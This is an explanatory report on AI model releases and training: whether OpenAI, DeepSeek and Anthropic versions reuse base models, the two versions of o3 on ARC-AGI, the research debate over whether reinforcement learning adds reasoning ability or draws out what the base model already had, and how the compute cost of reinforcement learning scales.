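OpenAI has not published a comparable family tree. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The passage is about reinforcement learning, so it probably means that o3's reinforcement learning used about ten times as much compute as o1's. Epoch AI reads it similarly. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model.

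OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools. The o3 system card, a safety report published with the model, describes training on long chains of thought and lists broad sources of data, such as public web pages and material from partners. The launch announcement does not name the base model of o1 or o3.

The idea that o1 and o3 share a base is therefore an inference. When Epoch AI estimated the gains from reasoning training, it assumed that o1 was GPT-4o with such training added. Nat McAleese's remark that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning is consistent with either a shared base or a newer one, since OpenAI could have applied a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to either.

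Guesses based on a model's behaviour can be wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with help from a second model that judged them, but labelled this as speculation. McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, gave a simpler account in which a single language model learns by reinforcement learning.

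### Two models called o3

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the o3 it announced in December 2024. ARC Prize tested both on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its visual puzzles. The table combines the December results with those in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
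|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | $1.22 on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | $2.52 on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |

The preview used far more computation than the later o3, so their scores alone don't show that the model became much worse in four months. The preview generated about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in its lower-compute setting and about 57 million in its higher-compute setting. Each attempt averaged roughly 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher-compute setting's extra 12 points came from about 170 times as many attempts, with no change to the model's weights.

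OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the released model on them. The released model could interpret images as well as text, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products. ARC Prize could not separate the effects of these differences, so it is unclear from the results how much of the fall came from using less compute.

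The released model's scores are incomplete. At medium effort it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, so its true score could be as high as 60%. At high effort it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

The dollar costs are even less reliable than the scores, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the first tests. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the preview's cheaper run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize later listed the same run at $66,772, apparently using o1-pro's price. The run would cost about $8,900 at the later o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize used for the costs in the table. All three figures are for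 the same 111 million tokens, so the token count is a better measure of what the model did.

The released o3 was still a large advance. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reproduces earlier scores on this benchmark of 5% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview. Even at low effort, the released o3 scored about twice as high as o1-preview. But the 99-day interval runs from o1-preview to the announcement of a version of o3 that OpenAI did not release.

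### Signs of a reused base model

When a developer does not disclose which base model it used, outsiders look for indirect signs, such as the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no information. If two versions have the same cutoff, they may share a base. A later cutoff shows that the developer has added newer text, but it could have done so through continued pretraining of the same base.

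Another sign is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A developer normally chooses it before pretraining, so a new tokenizer suggests a new base. Price and speed can also be clues, because a model with more active parameters takes more computation to produce each token. V3 and R1, for example, use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models.

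V3.1 shows how easily these signs can mislead. DeepSeek made it by continuing pretraining from the V3 checkpoint on about 840 billion tokens, and announced an updated tokenizer configuration with it. The newly collected documents could also have moved the knowledge cutoff. An outsider who saw a new version number, a changed tokenizer and better results might well have concluded that DeepSeek had trained a new base from scratch.

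Price and speed are also unreliable signs of a new base model. With V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek made long texts much cheaper to process by retraining an existing base with a new attention mechanism. ARC Prize found that even the same model, o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, produced more tokens per second at low reasoning effort than at medium or high effort. Prices also depend on competition and on how efficiently a company runs its chips.

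For the GPT-5 series, the statements by Greg Brockman and The Next Web about GPT-5.5's new base are more useful than any of these technical signs. Together, the statements suggest that GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 relied on older pretraining.

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures don't fit neatly with this account, because they began to improve with GPT-5.3, two versions before the reported new base. OpenAI may have continued pretraining an older base, as with V3.1, which would explain why the figures improved before the new base arrived. In that case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would mainly be products of post-training, while GPT-5.3 would have an updated base and GPT-5.5 a new one. This is the most natural reading of the evidence, but it could easily be wrong.

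The evidence for the Claude 4 series is weaker. Anthropic released Claude 4.1 only 75 days after Claude 4, and Claude 4.8 only 42 days after Claude 4.7. Such short intervals make a reused base likely, but Anthropic could also have been pretraining the next model while it finished the current one. The small gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 doesn't show whether they share a base, because a new base can also bring a small gain.

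A change in size would be better evidence of a new base model, because a larger model normally needs its own pretraining run. Claude Mythos Preview was apparently larger than the Opus models, so it probably had a different base. Within the Claude 4 series, a new tokenizer or a later cutoff would be a reason to suspect new pretraining data, but neither would show that Anthropic had trained a new base model from scratch.

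### A test for repackaging

A release that reuses an old base model can still be a new product. R1 and V3 came from the same base, and R1 could solve many problems that V3 could not. It is fairer to call a release repackaged when customers could have gotten the advertised improvement by giving the old model more time or better tools.

Two questions help to tell the difference. Did the model's weights change? And does the gain remain when the old and new versions have the same test-time compute and the same tools? If S(m, c, t) is the score of model *m* with compute *c* and tools *t*, the gain that comes from the new weights is

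S(new, c, t) − S(old, c, t).

An announcement can easily compare a new model with an old one that had less compute or worse tools. DeepSeek's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, show how much tools matter. Without tools, V3.1 scored 15.9%, 1.8 points below R1-0528's 17.7%. With a search engine and the ability to run Python code, V3.1 scored 29.8%, 5 points above R1-0528's 24.8%. Comparing V3.1 with tools to R1-0528 without them would give an apparent gain of 12.1 points. Even the comparison in which both models had tools is imperfect, because DeepSeek had R1-0528 follow a fixed procedure for its searches.

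Tools can change a score far more than a new version does. With the same weights, R1-0528 answered 27.8% of the SimpleQA questions from memory and 92.3% with a search engine. DeepSeek also raised V3.2's score on BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find online, from 51.4% to 67.6% without changing the weights, by clearing the record of earlier tool use each time the model neared its length limit.

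Some products are close to being the same model with more computation per answer. OpenAI described o3-pro, released in June 2025, as a version of o3 "designed to think longer". Customers with hard problems may still want to pay for that, but it should not count as a new advance in training unless OpenAI shows that the weights improved too.

New weights alone don't make a release a meaningfully new model, because even trivial fine-tuning changes the weights. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, with a smaller penalty for long answers. Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.1% for V3.2, but its average answer was 23,000 tokens long, up from 16,000. On GPQA, it scored 3.3 points higher and used more than twice as many tokens. Although Speciale had new weights, much of its gain may have come from writing longer answers.

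R1-0528 raises the same doubt on a larger scale. Taking the most common answer from many attempts can produce a gain of similar size without new training, as it did for R1-Zero on AIME 2024. That method used far more than twice the tokens, so it does not show that R1 could have matched R1-0528 within 23,000 tokens per question. A fairer test would give R1 about two attempts per question and some way of choosing between them, or limit R1-0528 to 12,000 tokens. Other researchers can run either test because the weights of both models are public.

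A model that has learned to reason at length may look worse than it is if its reasoning is cut off, so it is better to compare models across a range of compute budgets. "Equal compute" can mean equal tokens, cost or waiting time. V3.2-Exp did not score clearly higher for the same number of tokens, but each token cost less on long texts, so a customer could get more of that work done for the same money.

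OpenAI reported that o3 scored higher than o1 on AIME 2025 for the same cost across the range it tested, and that o3 also did better in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time. These are the company's own results, but they support treating o3 as a real improvement over o1, whichever base model o3 used.

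## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what was there

If a gain remains when compute and tools are equal, it comes from the model's new weights. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already give, if only rarely, while others think it also builds skills that the base model lacked.

Customers can benefit either way, because they usually ask once and use the answer they get. A model that fixes a certain bug in 5% of its attempts mostly wastes the programmer's time, even though it can fix the bug. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model becomes worth paying for.

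If reinforcement learning only draws out what the base model contains, a developer that keeps retraining the same base will eventually run out of gains and have to wait for new pretraining before it can release a better model. If reinforcement learning builds new skills, one base could support releases for much longer.

### Pass@k

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

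pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Sampling *k* answers once and checking whether any is right gives a noisy result, so researchers sample a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those miss both correct answers. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

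Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.05. After reinforcement learning, it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 0.05 to 0.45. But pass@100 falls from about 0.99 to about 0.50, because the base model would almost certainly solve both problems in 100 attempts and the trained model can solve only one. The base model has the higher pass@k when k is 14 or more.

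A high pass@100 is useful to a customer only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests could run 100 attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who wants legal advice has no such tests. Pass@*k* is also a poor measure of ability when *k* is very large, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof.

### The case that the base model sets the limit

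In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave each model six sets of problems and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

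The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and overtook them. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

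The paper also lists which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

To follow the change during training, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and held back another 821 as a test.

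| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the test problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely changed. After that, the model improved a great deal on the training problems but only slightly on the test problems. At 128 problems a step, it had trained on each problem about 29 times by the end, so some of the later fall in pass@256 may come from the small training set rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

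The loss of coverage also depended on the method. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. These results are good evidence that the training added little coverage, but weaker evidence that it must reduce it.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and an answer very unlike the base model's usual ones is likely to be nonsense. Distillation does not have this limit, because the examples come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored well above its base model at every value of *k* that Yue and colleagues tested.

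Even if reinforcement learning only draws out ability the base model already had, developers have a lot of room to improve a model. The trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 under every algorithm tested. A developer could release several better versions by closing part of that gap, without teaching the model to solve anything new.

### Longer training and lucky guesses

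Some researchers replied that the experiments were too short and too narrow. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument of ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Mingjie Liu and others. ProRL suggested that earlier runs had often stayed within a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could really explore. It reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also some loss in pass@k, so its results give support to both sides. Since longer training on 2,000 problems made coverage worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment, the variety of problems probably matters as well as the length of the run.

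Wen and colleagues object to the measure. Answers on AIME are whole numbers, so a model can reach the correct one through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts make this more likely. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought and the answer are both correct.

They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model scored clearly higher on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the organisers published that exam after the base model's training data ended.

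The trained model's lead was less apparent on two easier tests, where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. The training brought no improvement on Minerva. It had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which may explain why it did not help with Minerva's physics problems.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a small, 8-billion-parameter model to judge them. The model checked each solution several times, and the team reported results under both strict and lenient rules for combining the verdicts. They also checked some of the judgements themselves. However, the model was trained on R1-0528's answers and may have favoured reasoning that resembled its own.

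Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing, so they read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. These results cover few problems and come from a smaller model, so they don't refute Wen and colleagues, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's correct answers.

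Programming is a better test because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the reinforcement-trained models there too, although the starting models had already been through some post-training. But Wen and colleagues cite another reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead over its starting model on a newer set of programming problems.

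### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward that checks only the answer. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it is faulty. In a large group of attempts, GRPO's average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for faulty reasoning,

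where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose *p* is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44, so correct reasoning has an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning has −0.36. Training makes correct reasoning more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

This argument does not settle the dispute, because it shows only that training makes a model that sometimes reasons correctly do so more often, and the other side agrees with that. Its proponents have stronger evidence in the lasting gap on AIME 2025.

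### Combining known skills

A cleaner test for new ability is to invent a task that the base model cannot have seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of letters. One function might move the first letter to the end, turning "abcd" into "bcda", and another might replace each letter with the next in the alphabet. Applying the second to the result of the first gives "cdeb". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on combinations of functions.

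The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task when the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at each one, but the model could not combine them until its training included simple combinations.

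They argue that pass@k comparisons are misleading when the base model already does well with many attempts, because training can then add little. That is a fair criticism of a test such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 96% of which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in 256 attempts. It applies less to the 2,821 harder problems, about a third of which the base model never solved.

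Other experiments have found limits to this kind of learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. When the examples for supervised fine-tuning included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the examples included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do every step. *Select and Improve* notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

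*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In its experiments with chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Starting with supervised training on combinations brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, the same two steps gave 48% and 61%. Direct reinforcement learning failed even with twice as many training tokens, probably because correct attempts were too rare to learn from.

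Whether reinforcement learning adds ability also depends on the type of task. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems that involved a new kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker results in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually could not solve problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that joining two pieces of a simulation is easier than inventing a new step in an argument.

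*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found a similar mixture of success and failure in a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and used arrangements of operations absent from training. But some arrangements remained difficult even when they required no more steps than the ones the models had mastered.

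These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. A model that goes from almost no successes to 60% on unseen combinations has gained something by any ordinary standard. But the new skill combines skills the model already had, and none of these experiments shows reinforcement learning producing those component skills.

### Random rewards

The most surprising evidence for the other side comes from training with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

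| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the untrained model's 64 answers | 27.1 points |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have been able to do better already. Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to the model's use of Python code to reason, even though it could not run the code. Before training, it wrote code in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90%.

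The shift toward writing code probably explains less than half of the gain. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and writing code every time would have added 11.5. The model must also have become more accurate within each kind of answer, perhaps by finishing more of them properly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of this model's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent it from reaching a final result.

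In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clip function, which favours behaviour that is already common. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping never limits the token's rise, but it can still limit its fall. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel out, and common behaviour becomes more common.

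By contrast, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse, although correct rewards still helped OLMo 2 considerably. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) did find gains for a Llama model, but only on two types of reasoning task. That model almost never wrote code, so a habit of writing code can't explain all such gains.

Memorised test questions may also contribute to the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining, Shao and colleagues found that the alternative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards had a clear advantage. The review also cites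 work that found the clipping effect too small to explain the gains, and it considers the question open.

Some of these gains are available without any training. Adding a single worked example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, a larger improvement than training with random rewards produced. Training on that same example raised the score even more. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better because of reinforcement learning should at least outperform a base model with examples in its prompt. A release that failed this test would be close to a repackaged base model, even though its weights had changed.

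The random-reward experiments show how easily a benchmark score can rise without new ability, at least in Qwen models. Because so many studies of reinforcement learning used Qwen, the experiments also weaken some of the evidence on both sides. Correct rewards did better than random ones on new problems and worked on more models, so the experiments do not show that correct rewards teach nothing.

### Controlling every stage of training

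Most of these disputes persist because nobody outside the company that trained a base model knows exactly what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million parameters each) from scratch on artificial word problems. A problem might describe the animals in a zoo and require a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The researchers accepted a solution only if every step was right, so lucky guesses at the answer didn't count.

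The researchers pretrained models on problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems with two to ten operations, this training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with up to 20 operations, by as much as 42%. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard did not bring such gains.

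Zhang and colleagues conclude that each side is right about different tasks. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, while Yuan and colleagues used a task that the model's training had hardly covered. This is the best reconciliation available, but it comes from tiny models trained on only one kind of problem. It is much harder to tell which tasks are just beyond a real base model's ability.

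Pretraining still had to include enough basic examples. In another experiment, the models learned long problems in one setting but saw only the simplest problems in a second. If those simple problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not transfer the longer reasoning to the second setting. With 1%, the transfer worked even for problems with 20 operations.

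The researchers also divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and continued pretraining on problems of 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for continued pretraining and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems just beyond the original range. More reinforcement learning helped most on the longest problems. A developer with an old base model may therefore get more from its next round of reinforcement learning by continuing pretraining first.

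### Tasks with tools

A model that can search or run programs receives new information during the task, so repeated attempts without tools may not be a good substitute. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) added a second limit to pass@k, the number *T* of times the model can use a tool in each attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model normally has to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't solve the problem.

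The study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two trained versions, one fine-tuned on expert examples and one trained with GRPO on the same 200 questions. For each model, the table shows how many of the 100 problems of each type it solved at least once in 64 attempts with up to five searches.

| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved after reinforcement learning | No longer solved |
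|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second using the result of the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the gap between the starting model and the one trained with reinforcement learning grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning with tools teaches new abilities.

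The evidence is thin, because the claim about dependent searches rests on six problems, five gained and one lost. If each problem were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Adding the independent searches gives ten gained and two lost, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning compares more favourably with fine-tuning. On dependent searches, it solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once.

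The practical benefit was also small. On the first attempt, the model trained with reinforcement learning and the original did about equally well on these tasks, so a customer who asked once would hardly have noticed the difference. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and that the improvement was in how it used the information it found. This sounds more like drawing out an ability than adding one, even though the trained model could solve more problems.

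### From small models to commercial ones

Most of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters because large reinforcement learning runs are expensive, as Wen and colleagues point out. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amount of compute open-source projects use. Yue and colleagues generated about 460,000 answers in the run shown in the table of training steps above, while DeepSeek generated more than ten times as many for R1-Zero, from a model almost a hundred times as large. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs could eventually surpass the base model.

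Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, because the companies do not release the base models behind them. DeepSeek has published the weights of both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so researchers with enough chips could measure pass@k before and after a large reinforcement learning run. Benchmark gains in commercial releases can't show whether the training added ability or drew out what was there, since those scores usually reflect one attempt or a few.

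The basic limit should apply at any size, because a larger model also learns only from the attempts it makes. But commercial developers have better ways around it. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept only invented tasks its model could sometimes solve, much like the selection Zhang and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues also suggest repeating the selection as the model improves, so that tasks that were once too hard become useful practice. Over many rounds, a model could become very different from its base model even if each round only made rare successes common.

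Long tasks make the distinction less clear. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it finishes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model finishes about 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model now completes a task it would almost never have completed before. In real tasks, a model can often notice a mistake and go back, but the calculation shows why small-*k* results on short mathematics problems may be weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

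Reinforcement learning on commercial models therefore probably both adds ability and draws out what was there, with the balance likely shifting towards new ability as tasks get longer and training more varied. This conclusion is extrapolated from small models. Even if Yue and colleagues are right at every scale, a developer could still raise the limit through continued pretraining or distillation from a stronger model, neither of which requires pretraining from scratch.

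## How the cost of reinforcement learning grows and what that does to release intervals

Reinforcement learning could support frequent releases partly because it was cheap at first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about eight days for $202,000. A developer that keeps scaling up reinforcement learning eventually loses that advantage, even if the training continues to improve the model.

Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten every four months while pretraining compute stays the same.

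| Month | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Total compared with four months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute, while reinforcement learning starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months. The first increase, from 1 to 10, adds only 9% to the total. After eight months, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole training budget. If that budget grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. The developer could also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but when reinforcement learning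 already has half the budget, this can at most double it.

A larger run also takes longer unless the developer adds chips. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, a run ten times as large as R1-Zero's would have taken about three weeks, and one a hundred times as large almost seven months. A developer that reuses an old base model has already paid for pretraining and can spend all of its current budget on later stages, but the number of chips it has still limits how quickly it can finish them.

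### Epoch AI's forecast and what followed

Epoch AI made a similar argument in *How far can reasoning models scale*, written after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It started from the tenfold rise in compute between o1 and o3, about four months apart. As a rough guide to the absolute amount, it used R1's reinforcement learning, which it put at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap that would close in about nine months if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI therefore expected reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute within about a year. Its growth would then fall to around fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

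DeepSeek's later figures suggest that the estimate for R1 was more than three times too high. But because compute is growing so fast, an error of that size moves the forecast by only about two months.

xAI's reinforcement learning compute apparently caught up with its pretraining compute sooner than Epoch AI expected. In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced a model trained with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI reported using more than ten times as much compute as in any earlier run of this kind and making the training six times as efficient. It had also collected checkable problems in many fields beyond mathematics and programming. xAI gave no exact ratio between the two stages, but Toby Ord noted in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a chart in the launch video suggested they used about equal compute. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder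 Jimmy Ba claimed that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model. Ba is unlikely to have known his rivals' figures, but if he was roughly right, they could still increase their compute cheaply one more time.

DeepSeek's spending grew much more slowly. Its post-training budget rose from 5.5% of pretraining for R1-Zero and R1 to more than 10% for V3.2, only about a twofold increase unless the true figure for V3.2 was far above 10%. Measured from the 0.2% for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the increase would be fiftyfold, but that figure leaves out the work on R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's gains in reasoning to this extra reinforcement learning and suggests that still more would help.

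By April 2026, most of Epoch AI's own measures showed progress speeding up, not slowing down as it had thought possible. OpenAI's ECI scores, however, rose 19 points a year from o1-preview to o3 but only about 11 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. This would fit with the cheapest gains coming first, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true rates could be the same.

Epoch AI had also said that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, so nobody outside them can tell whether that growth did slow.

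### Predicting a run from its first half

A developer that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining needs to know in advance what it will get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that could predict this. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model answer each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

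R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here *C* is the compute used so far and R(C) is the share of correct answers. R₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* at 2. It reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 8,000, 57.6% after 16,000 and 59.4% after 32,000. The last doubling takes another 16,000 GPU-hours and adds less than two percentage points. A developer in that position would do better to release the model and change something else.

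In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, fitted to the same results, predicted that the model would eventually reach 100%. For Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, an S-curve fitted to results up to 16,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted performance up to 45,000. Three runs with the same settings gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average.

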